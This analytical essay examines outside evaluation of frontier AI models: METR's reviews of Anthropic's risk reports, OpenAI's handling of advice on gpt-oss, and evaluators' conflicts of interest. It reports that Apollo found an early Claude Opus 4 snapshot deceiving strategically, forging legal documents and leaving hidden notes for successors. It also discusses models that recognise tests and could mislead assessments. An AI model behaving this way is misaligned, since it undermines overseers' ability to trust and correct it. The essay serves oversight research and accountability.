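METR next reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

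METR accepted the conclusion based on its own evaluations of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. The lack of reports is better evidence here than the lack of incidents was in March, because many people would have reason to announce that a model had automated their field, whereas a model sabotaging its developer would try to avoid notice.

Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because Anthropic had asked too few people, framed the questions badly and offered answers that were too coarse. For example, if a survey asks only whether a model can replace a researcher, someone who thinks it can do nine-tenths of the job and someone who thinks it can do none of it will both answer no. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated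 answers to such surveys. A larger sample would not fix that if people tend to misjudge the model in the same way.

Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR called this a significant issue with the presentation of the evidence. To see why one answer can matter, suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could do a junior colleague's job. Nineteen say no and one leaves the question blank, but the company reports 20 noes. If the 20 were a random sample of a large staff, 20 noes would imply with 95% confidence that at most about 14% of the staff would say yes. If the missing answer was a yes, that limit would be about 22%.

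Even that understates the problem, because the company wants to know what the model can do, not how many people share an opinion. One researcher who has watched the model do the job knows more about this than nineteen who have never tested it on that job. The person who left the question blank may have had nothing to say or may have been the only one with a complicated answer.

METR's objection to the argument would apply even if the survey were perfect. METR said Anthropic had asked whether the model could automate research but had overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. That acceleration could contribute to the same danger.

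Anthropic has to write such reports for stronger models too, and a method that gives the right answer about a weak model is of little use if it would give the same answer about a dangerous one. METR could find this flaw only by judging the argument separately from its conclusion. For a weak model, Anthropic could say in its defence that a short survey may be enough, because everyone who uses the model can see that it cannot run a research programme.

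### Why METR published two versions

METR published two versions of its March review and two of its May review. In March it reviewed the sabotage report Anthropic completed on 11 February and a revised text METR received on 3 March. In May it published an original review and an updated one that covered Anthropic's planned changes. Both times, METR advised readers to use the earlier review because it dealt with the report as METR first received it.

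METR kept its main objection after Anthropic changed the February Risk Report. In the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still thought that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

If METR had published only the second reviews, readers would not know how good Anthropic's work was before outsiders helped to improve it. For example, one company might submit a report with 20 flaws and fix 15 after the reviewer points them out, while another submits a report with five flaws and fixes none. The final reviews would each list five flaws, so the companies would look equally careful. Someone reading an unreviewed report from the first company would not know to expect about 20 flaws.

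In a second review, the reviewer is partly judging changes that it asked for, which auditors' ethical rules call a self-review threat. An evaluator that has spent weeks persuading a company to rewrite a paragraph may judge the new version too favorably.

Publishing both versions has some drawbacks. Critics may repeat an objection the developer has already addressed, and a developer that expects its early mistakes to become public may wait longer before sharing a draft, though it might use that time to check its own work. The appendix comparing the two reviews reduces the risk of confusion. METR also promised a further review if Anthropic's public update contained other changes that materially affected METR's opinion. Without that promise, a developer could get approval for one text and publish another.

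### October 2026: a review under a veto

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The reviews appeared 16 days apart, but their terms were very different.

The earlier review is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part of it. The reviewers began work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for outside evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. They called the review "relatively lightweight" and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

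Anthropic made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording and method after Anthropic commented, but they changed no conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summed up the result as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

METR's criticism of the method is quite credible, because Anthropic could have vetoed it and didn't. Its agreement with Anthropic about the risk is less informative, since Anthropic had no reason to block that. The statement that no conclusion changed covers only the period after Anthropic saw the text, so it doesn't rule out that the veto influenced the reviewers earlier, since they knew about it while they were writing.

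The section under review also shows why a critic might accept Anthropic's individual claims but not how it combines them. Anthropic claimed that unknown, severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was "very unlikely". It supported this with four narrower claims, about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and its alignment assessment, but in each it rated the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

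Several weaker assurances can add up to a strong one if they would not all fail for the same reason. Two checks that each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time will both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if they fail independently. But if both fail in the same cases, because the model recognises the test, they will both miss it 20% of the time and the second check adds nothing. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones may share this weakness, since models that recognise tests could have misled Anthropic in both cases. Anthropic listed among the section's limitations that evaluation awareness might be more prevalent than it believed, so it had partly accepted the objection METR made in March.

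### November 2026: "not yet by a factor of 2"

METR reviewed the section on automated research using the much greater access it had for its acceleration assessment, which it published on the same day. This time Anthropic had no veto. METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This appears to be the policy threshold of doubled progress, which Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met.

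In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

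METR was working from Anthropic's own figures, so this dispute was about presentation. An estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure the acceleration of research that precisely. If the error in the estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%.

Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance. If, for example, the company thought there was a 65% chance that the true figure was below its estimate, the chance that the figure was above 2 could be at most 35%. Readers of a risk report would still want to know about a one-in-three chance that a warning threshold had been crossed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported in August only that the company did not yet believe its research was moving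 twice as fast, so its readers had no way of knowing how close the estimate was.

Anthropic's wording is defensible as a statement of its best guess. A company with a threshold has to decide which side of it a model is on, and if it counted every near miss as a crossing, the real threshold would be lower than the one in its policy. But Anthropic could have made a clear decision and still stated its uncertainty. It could have written that it estimated an acceleration slightly below two and might already have exceeded two, without revealing how it does its research. Leaving out the uncertainty also matters more for an early warning than for other thresholds, because an early warning is meant to give people time to prepare.

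Anthropic came closer to METR's position when it warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and Sam McCandlish broadly agreed with METR. Neither statement explains why Anthropic left its doubt out of the public report in August.

METR's own wording is open to a similar complaint. "Plausible" could mean a 20% or a 60% chance, and readers might respond quite differently to each. An evaluator that asks a developer to be more exact about its uncertainty should give at least a rough probability too.

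### Would auditors' opinions work better?

Financial auditors also have to tell the public whether to rely on a company's account of itself, and they do so using four standard opinions. An unqualified opinion means that the accounts are fairly stated in all material respects. A problem is material if it could influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. The international auditing standard ISA 705 covers the other three opinions, which auditors choose between based on the kind of problem they have found and how pervasive its effects are. Effects are pervasive if, for example, they involve a large part of the accounts rather than one or two items.

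| What the auditor found | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain misstatements | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a stated problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor says the accounts as a whole are wrong. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion because it does not know enough to form one.

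METR's reviews are hard to place on this scale because the answer depends on what the opinion is about. The placements below are approximate.

| METR's review | Opinion on the level of risk | Opinion on Anthropic's case for it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unqualified | Unqualified, or qualified on hidden reasoning |
| March 2026, sabotage | Unqualified | Qualified |
| May 2026, automated research | Unqualified | Adverse |
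| October 2026, misalignment | Unqualified | Probably qualified |
| November 2026, automated research | Unqualified | Qualified on the warning threshold |

If METR gave an opinion only on the level of risk, all five reviews would give the same verdict, and readers would not learn that METR's view of the reasoning had changed. The May review would lose the most information. Financial audits can also leave readers unaware of poor reasoning behind a correct figure. Suppose a company guesses that its building is worth £10 million, and the auditor's own valuation is the same. The accounts contain no misstatement, so the auditor can give an unqualified opinion and raise the guesswork with the directors in private. Under the same approach, METR would have approved Anthropic's conclusion in public and sent its criticism of the survey to the company.

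An adverse opinion on Anthropic's case would mislead readers in the other direction. Many would take it to mean that METR thought Opus 4.6 was dangerous, when METR thought only that Anthropic had failed to show it was safe.

The scale also depends on things that AI evaluators do not have. Auditors compare accounts with established accounting rules, but no rule defines how small a risk must be to count as "very low". Auditors also gather evidence about the business itself. Jurkovic and colleagues read only Anthropic's report, so they would have had to disclaim an opinion if asked to certify its facts. And Anthropic could have stopped the October review from appearing, whereas a company that must publish audited accounts cannot leave out an adverse opinion.

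An auditor cannot soften a standard opinion unnoticed, which is one advantage of the format that evaluators could borrow. Everyone can see a change from a qualified opinion to an unqualified one, but few readers would notice if a reviewer moved a criticism from the summary to page 14.

METR's ratings of information, rigour and agreement are more informative than a single opinion, but its severity scale has the same gap as the auditors'. METR reserves "critical" for a flaw that is likely to affect the report's key conclusion. If METR has other reasons to accept the conclusion, even a hopeless argument for it can count only as a "significant" issue. In May, METR used "significant" for problems that would probably have made it reject the conclusion if it had known nothing else. METR could fix this by adding a rating for whether it would accept the conclusion from the developer's evidence alone.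 It answered that question in a sentence of its May summary, and that sentence was more informative than the severity ratings.

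## Do developers act on evaluators' published advice?

Anthropic revised its risk reports after METR criticised them, and readers know this because METR also reviewed the revised versions. Most outside findings get no second review, so finding out whether a developer acted on one means searching the developer's later publications.

### Counting public responses

Stephen Casper and three co-authors made that search on a large scale in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of the findings as adverse results that concerned a particular model or developer and might be a safety hazard under the developers' own published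 frameworks. Of those 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

A company's response counted only if it was a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the finding. The authors found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

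The definition excludes every fix that a company made quietly, so the true response rate could be much higher than 14%. If companies publicly credited outsiders for only one in four of the fixes they made in response, the true rate would be about 56%. A developer that publicly explained why a finding was mistaken would also count as not having responded, because an explanation is not a mitigation. A study that starts from published findings also misses problems that developers fixed before publication, like those that METR dropped from its first review of Anthropic.

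The 14% could also be too high, since it relies on companies' own accounts of what they changed and why. Casper and colleagues conclude only that public evidence of consistent responses is limited. The lack of evidence is itself a fair complaint, because a fix that nobody can confirm gives outsiders little reason to trust the model.

### METR's advice on gpt-oss

OpenAI and METR both published counts of what OpenAI did with METR's advice on gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and train away its safeguards. Before the release, OpenAI simulated such an attack by training versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. It then tested whether these versions reached the "High" level of dangerous ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track severe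 risks.

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise this method while the paper describing it was still a draft. The reviewers saw the draft, trial results from an older model and details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers who wrote the paper. METR (2025) published its account of the review in October. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

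OpenAI wanted only advice that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or add new ones, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. These limits make the share of advice it adopted hard to compare with other adoption rates, because a developer that rules out time-consuming changes in advance will probably accept more of the remaining advice.

METR made 17 recommendations and labelled six of them high-urgency. The table gives METR's count of how many OpenAI implemented.

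| Kind of recommendation | High-urgency | All |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out the model's abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1, partly addressed | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI implemented only three of the 11 less urgent recommendations. It mostly declined to add tests, perhaps because adding a test takes more work than changing a training run that was already planned.

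The urgent advice improved the evidence. Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baselines on every biology test but ProtocolQA, one of four, so ProtocolQA could decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI added procedures with deliberate errors to the training data and built a similar test from material not available online. The retrained model still scored below the experts on both tests, and OpenAI concluded that it was not High. This shows that OpenAI would improve its tests on an outsider's advice, but not that it would delay or cancel a release.

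OpenAI published its reasons for refusing three high-urgency recommendations, without saying who had made them:

- One reviewer wanted every test to let the model try several times and keep its best answer. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little gain from running everything again.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same safety signal, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope.
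- OpenAI also declined to measure how far an open model could fill the gaps that closed models leave by refusing dangerous requests. It said that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks it used, so the comparison would reveal little.

An outside expert could dispute each of these reasons, but OpenAI refused another eight recommendations without publicly explaining why. It acted on 11 of the 22 it received from all reviewers. OpenAI did explain to METR why it refused METR's own recommendations.

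METR's most important recommendation was that OpenAI set clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI lists this among the recommendations it implemented, but METR considers it only partly addressed. OpenAI first described a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Without the thresholds, outsiders can check OpenAI's test scores but not whether those scores justify its decision.

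This disagreement probably explains why OpenAI says it acted on nine of METR's 17 recommendations and METR counts eight. It is harder to explain why OpenAI reports that reviewers labelled 12 of the 22 recommendations high-urgency. If METR made 17 recommendations and labelled six of them high-urgency, the other reviewers made only five, so the total could be at most 11. OpenAI may have merged some recommendations or counted them differently, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI did not say which reviewer made each one.

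METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says that its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI made it remove one passage. The passage compared the published paper with an earlier draft to discuss how OpenAI followed up on the request for clear criteria. The public therefore can't see how OpenAI's text changed on the point where the two still disagree.

### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

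Apollo Research gave more drastic advice in the spring of 2025, after Anthropic hired it to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied before. In some tests the snapshot forged legal documents and left hidden notes for its successors. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but wrote that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

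Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and replied that the findings largely matched its own. It attributed them mostly to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that a business or developer gives a model). It added that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that some had artificial details. Even so, it called the increase in such behaviour over an earlier model "highly concerning".

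Anthropic did not release that snapshot. While investigating the obedience problem, it found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes to training. It did not have Apollo's tests rerun on the final model before release. Based on similar scenarios it ran itself, it believed the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models. A writer in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" not to bring Apollo back, but thought companies that admitted no risks at all were far worse.

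Apollo later tested the released model and published the results in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. When the prompt only stated a goal, or in one test gave none, the model schemed about half as often as the early snapshot, but still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When the prompt told the model that nothing but its goal mattered, there was no significant change overall, with results improving on four tasks and worsening on three. Anthropic's training had helped, but the company's assurance before release was rather more optimistic than these results justify.

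Whether Anthropic followed the advice depends on how one reads it. Read literally, the advice covered only the early snapshot, and Anthropic released a different one. Anthropic's reply did not address the warning against internal deployment. Apollo Research has since said that some people misunderstood the statement, and that it is still unsure whether the advice was overly cautious. Apollo had not known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards the company planned. It now thinks it should have recommended finding the cause of the scheming and doing more safety training before any deployment, both of which Anthropic did at least in part.

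### Dissent in the developer's own document

A developer has no reason to invent advice against releasing its own model, so readers can be confident that Apollo gave it. In that respect, criticism in a system card is at least as credible as criticism on the evaluator's site. Anthropic's card also reached a large audience, and Fortune (2025) reported the advice within days of the launch.

The system card is a worse guide to how much the criticism matters. Anthropic's reply came last, and the card's readers had no results from the final model to compare with it. On its own site, Apollo could publish the retest, link to full transcripts and correct its wording. Some of what Apollo published there helped Anthropic, including the halved rate and Apollo's doubts about its own advice.

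Apollo's post was not fully independent either, because Apollo published its results on the early snapshot with Anthropic's permission. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where evaluators need approval to publish work they did under a non-disclosure agreement before a model's release, but not to publish independent tests of a released model. An evaluator may therefore need consent to reveal that it advised against a release.

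Readers can infer little about other cases from a single published objection. If Anthropic had left Apollo's advice out of its system card, readers would have had no sign that anything was missing. A system card would be better evidence if the developer promised in advance to publish every outside recommendation about release, in the evaluator's words.

### Did publication make the difference?

Even when a developer makes a recommended change, it may not be because the advice was published. OpenAI acted on METR's gpt-oss recommendations before METR published them. The prospect of publication may have encouraged OpenAI to take them seriously, but private advice might have worked just as well.

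The developer may also have planned the change already. Anthropic had seen much of the same behaviour in its own tests and found the missing dataset through its own investigation, so it might have retrained Opus 4 without Apollo. However, Anthropic is the only source for this account. A developer may have reason to say it already knew about a problem, to look competent, or to credit the evaluator, to look responsive.

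Advice that developers refuse may never become public. Suppose evaluators make 100 recommendations and developers adopt 40. If all 40 become public but only 15 of the 60 refusals do, developers will appear to have adopted 73% of the recommendations (40 of 55). This error makes developers look more responsive than they are, whereas the Belfer study's strict definition can make them look less responsive. The size of either error is unknown, so the public record isn't yet enough to tell how often developers take outside advice.

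Exit clauses can also hide a developer's refusal to act on advice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the public may then learn only that a review took place.

### What a public log would add

A public log would list each recommendation with its date and urgency, the developer's response and reasons, and the evaluator's view of whether the response was adequate. Security testers already publish tables that show which faults a client has fixed. An entry for the disputed gpt-oss item might read:

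One recommendation, rated high urgency, was that OpenAI publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High capability. OpenAI said it had implemented this, and that it uses a holistic process and has internal thresholds. METR considered the recommendation partly addressed, because OpenAI had not shared the thresholds or the reasons for them.

Such a log would have cleared up the mismatched counts and shown which advice OpenAI refused without giving public reasons. Its dates would show whether a change came before or after publication. A developer could show whether it had already planned a change by giving a third party a sealed list of its plans before receiving the evaluator's advice. If the change was on the list, the evaluator would deserve little credit for it.

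Some log entries would reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full findings to the company and an oversight body, and giving the public a structured statement of the result and its limitations. The oversight body could then hold the company to any corrective action. A log could work the same way, with the oversight body confirming the status of entries the public cannot read.

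A log could also distort the advice. If people judged developers by the share of recommendations they adopted, developers would have a reason to ask for easy ones, and an evaluator that wanted to look influential would have a reason to supply them. Counting urgent recommendations separately helps, as METR's table shows, but the evaluator still decides what is urgent.

Evaluators might also become reluctant to give tentative warnings. Apollo meant its advice on Opus 4 as a "soft recommendation", but the wording in the system card didn't include that qualification. If log entries also included the evaluator's confidence and what evidence would change its mind, an evaluator could warn early without seeming more certain than it was.

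## Do money, staff and social ties to developers weaken what evaluators say?

An evaluator that advises against a release may lose a fee, a friendship or access to the next model. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias an evaluator's judgement. Such a tie can affect what the evaluator studies, how firmly it words criticism, and whether it insists on publishing.

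| Tie to the developer | How it could bias the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Fees | It softens its wording to keep the contract |
| Free computing credits | It prefers topics that the company will support, and fears losing credits that it needs for other work |
| Shares | It hesitates to publish findings that would lower their value |
| Staff moving between the two | They go easy on a future employer, or on work they did for a past one |
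| Friendships and shared offices | It gives the company the benefit of the doubt |
| Need for future access | It drops awkward claims and accepts restrictions on publishing |

Critics have documented examples of all of these. They have shown much less about whether the ties changed any finding.

### Fees and free computing

METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and METR says it cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models.

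Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that METR's would sell for many millions of dollars, though Gyges is sure METR would never resell them. How METR uses them matters more. When a company gives METR tokens to test its own model, it only covers a cost of the test. But METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, so a company that stopped supplying them after a harsh report would damage work unrelated to that report. Readers could judge this risk better if METR published the value of the tokens from each company, because hardly anyone would care if they were worth 2% of its budget, but 40% would be a serious dependence.

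An evaluator that refuses fees may still not fully control its text. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final version. METR disclosed both facts in a "note on independence" at the top.

In a very different arrangement, Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, but that the company said the money should come from pooled or government sources and that neither exists yet.

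An evaluator that depends on fees from the company it evaluates has a reason to go easy on it, which is the usual complaint about rating agencies paid by bond issuers. For Accenture, the evaluation fees may matter less than the rest of its business with Anthropic. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture focused on Claude, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe for companies to use, it would be warning Accenture's clients against a product that Accenture's consultants help them adopt.

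Pooled funding would solve only part of the problem. If every developer paid into a common fund by a fixed formula, and someone other than the developers chose the evaluators, Faculty could publish a harsh report on Anthropic without losing its next fee, but Accenture could still lose consulting work because of it.

Developers' money can pay for a larger staff than METR has. Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees, few of whom probably work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. A small nonprofit that refuses fees may miss problems because it has too few people to look for them. Evaluators that are both large and free of developers' money would need another source of funding.

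### Shares, and an offer to buy the evaluator

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, received an investment from OpenAI's rival Anthropic in April 2025. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good by remaining separate.

These ties could bias Goodfire in opposite directions. Anthropic's stake might make it harsh on OpenAI, while the possibility that OpenAI might still buy it could make it gentle. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. Goodfire reportedly turned down $5 billion, which is some evidence that money does not decide what it does, because few firms would refuse that much.

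*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses Goodfire as an example to criticise AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator. It does not expressly bar one of that company's competitors from doing so, though the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shareholding. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

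American heart specialists face the same problem when they write treatment guidelines. They treat a tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a competing drug or device. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator could use the same rule for staff, so that an expert with a conflict of interest could explain a technical point but not help decide the conclusion.

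### People who change sides

AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman objects that someone who left the developer last month, or who is considering a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

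This gap has already mattered in METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Bak-Coleman points to METR's own disclosure that one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, even though METR correctly answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. METR deserves credit for reporting the talks, but the team had the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time people, so one person could have had a lot of influence. To judge the conflict, readers would need to know what that person worked on and whether colleagues without such ties checked it.

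Moves from developers to evaluators are harder to judge. Bak-Coleman found that a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. Former employees may still own shares or feel loyal to old colleagues, but they may also know which internal tests are unreliable. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. A ban on former employees would therefore make evaluators more independent but less competent.

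OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are minimum gaps between two roles, in its protocols for embedded assessors. A cooling-off period protects a developer's secrets if it stops an assessor from going straight to a rival, but to protect readers it would have to cover jobs at the developer itself. For example, if an assessor could not join OpenAI for a year after finishing a report on it, the hope of a job there would have less influence on the report.

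Who applies the rules matters too. In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI can screen the embedded staff for conflicts of interest. It has a strong reason to reject someone with shares in Anthropic, but much less reason to reject someone who hopes to work at OpenAI. Transluce has its own independence and transparency policy, and it most needs to look for conflicts that favour OpenAI itself, rather than rely on OpenAI to find them.

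### Friends, donors and a shared office

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said companies should embed evaluators such as METR and compared them to bank supervisors. Gyges, writing afterwards in September 2026, thinks the comparison is absurd because a bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers, while Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes.

Gyges thinks the most serious objection concerns METR's social ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it worked in Constellation, a research centre that also hosted some AI company staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

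Gyges also traces METR's money back towards Anthropic's investors:

- Investors in Anthropic are the primary funders of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI that used to be called Open Philanthropy.
- Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.
- It funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off.
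- It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million.

Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood the RAND money would probably go to METR, but admits to having no proof. This indirect link is a weaker tie than a fee. For it to bias a report, METR's staff would have to believe that criticising Anthropic might lose them grants, and that a funder set up to give money away would put its donors' investments first. That is possible, but nobody has produced evidence of it. The link does show a limit of METR's rule on donations, which covers the employees of AI companies but not their investors.

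Others have attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That timing is a good defence against the charge that the investigator was assessing a spouse's organisation, provided the appointment was not already under discussion, but it would not be a defence for any future work the investigator does on OpenAI.

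If the movement's ideas bias evaluators, the bias may well be towards alarm, since people who join METR because they fear losing control of AI may be quick to see signs of it. Friendship with Anthropic's staff would more often make them lenient towards the company. An evaluator could therefore exaggerate the danger of AI in general and also trust a particular developer too much.

Shared beliefs can also affect which risks get attention. Eric Syphard, who heads AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations do not measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so Syphard has an interest in finding gaps in other people's. Still, anyone can easily check his claim by listing the topics that evaluators have published on.

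*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the argument from METR to the whole AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. Many of its members share donors or staff. A METR board member, for example, was a founding adviser to Transluce. This makes a second opinion from another evaluator a weaker remedy, because two teams with the same friends, funders and assumptions may make the same mistake.

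Bak-Coleman takes a test for independence from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. METR's staff are supposed to record every potential conflict and what the people involved contributed, then ask whether an outsider who read this record would "have materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman suggests imagining that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the evaluators. Most people would trust such evaluators less. But an oil regulator can hire from a large engineering profession, while few people outside the AI companies' social circle yet know how to test a frontier model.

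METR's best reply to Gyges is that it never sought to be a bank supervisor. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not intended to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Gyges anticipates this reply and blames METR for not correcting Amodei. The reply has also weakened since METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices, because, whatever METR calls its work, the public now relies on it for something close to oversight.

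Gyges proposed that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. The review would be cheap compared with the evaluations. The firm could confirm what each person had declared and whether the people with the closest ties had stayed out of the relevant decisions, but it could not judge whether friendships had affected METR's reasoning.

### METR's footnote about its own relationships

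The clearest evidence that a tie affected a published report is a footnote to the Frontier Risk Report's summary. METR admitted there that its working relationships with companies had influenced its judgement calls, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that were weak and minor.

Even if each of those cuts was right, the report could still have ended up too favorable to the company. Suppose a draft contains ten weak and minor claims about a company, five flattering and five unflattering. A strict editor would cut all ten, but an editor worried about the relationship might cut only the unflattering five and could defend every cut. METR does not say in the footnote whether it held flattering claims to the same standard. An evaluator could guard against this by asking a colleague who has no contact with the company to pick out the draft's weakest claims, whether flattering or unflattering.

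METR's need for continued cooperation was enough to influence the report, and METR cannot give that up in the way it gave up fees.

### FrontierMath, where the disclosure came late

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, without saying that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%.

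OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was preparing a set of problems OpenAI could not see. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know OpenAI was involved. Epoch said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and admitted it should have negotiated harder.

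Nobody showed that OpenAI's funding had changed a problem or a score. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems, but OpenAI had used a different version and more computing power for its own test, and the set of problems had changed too. The late disclosure still damaged trust, because people who might have accepted the funding if they had known about it from the start now had to wonder what else the contract covered. To avoid this, an evaluator has to secure the right to name its funder before it takes the money.

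### Does disclosing a tie remove the bias?

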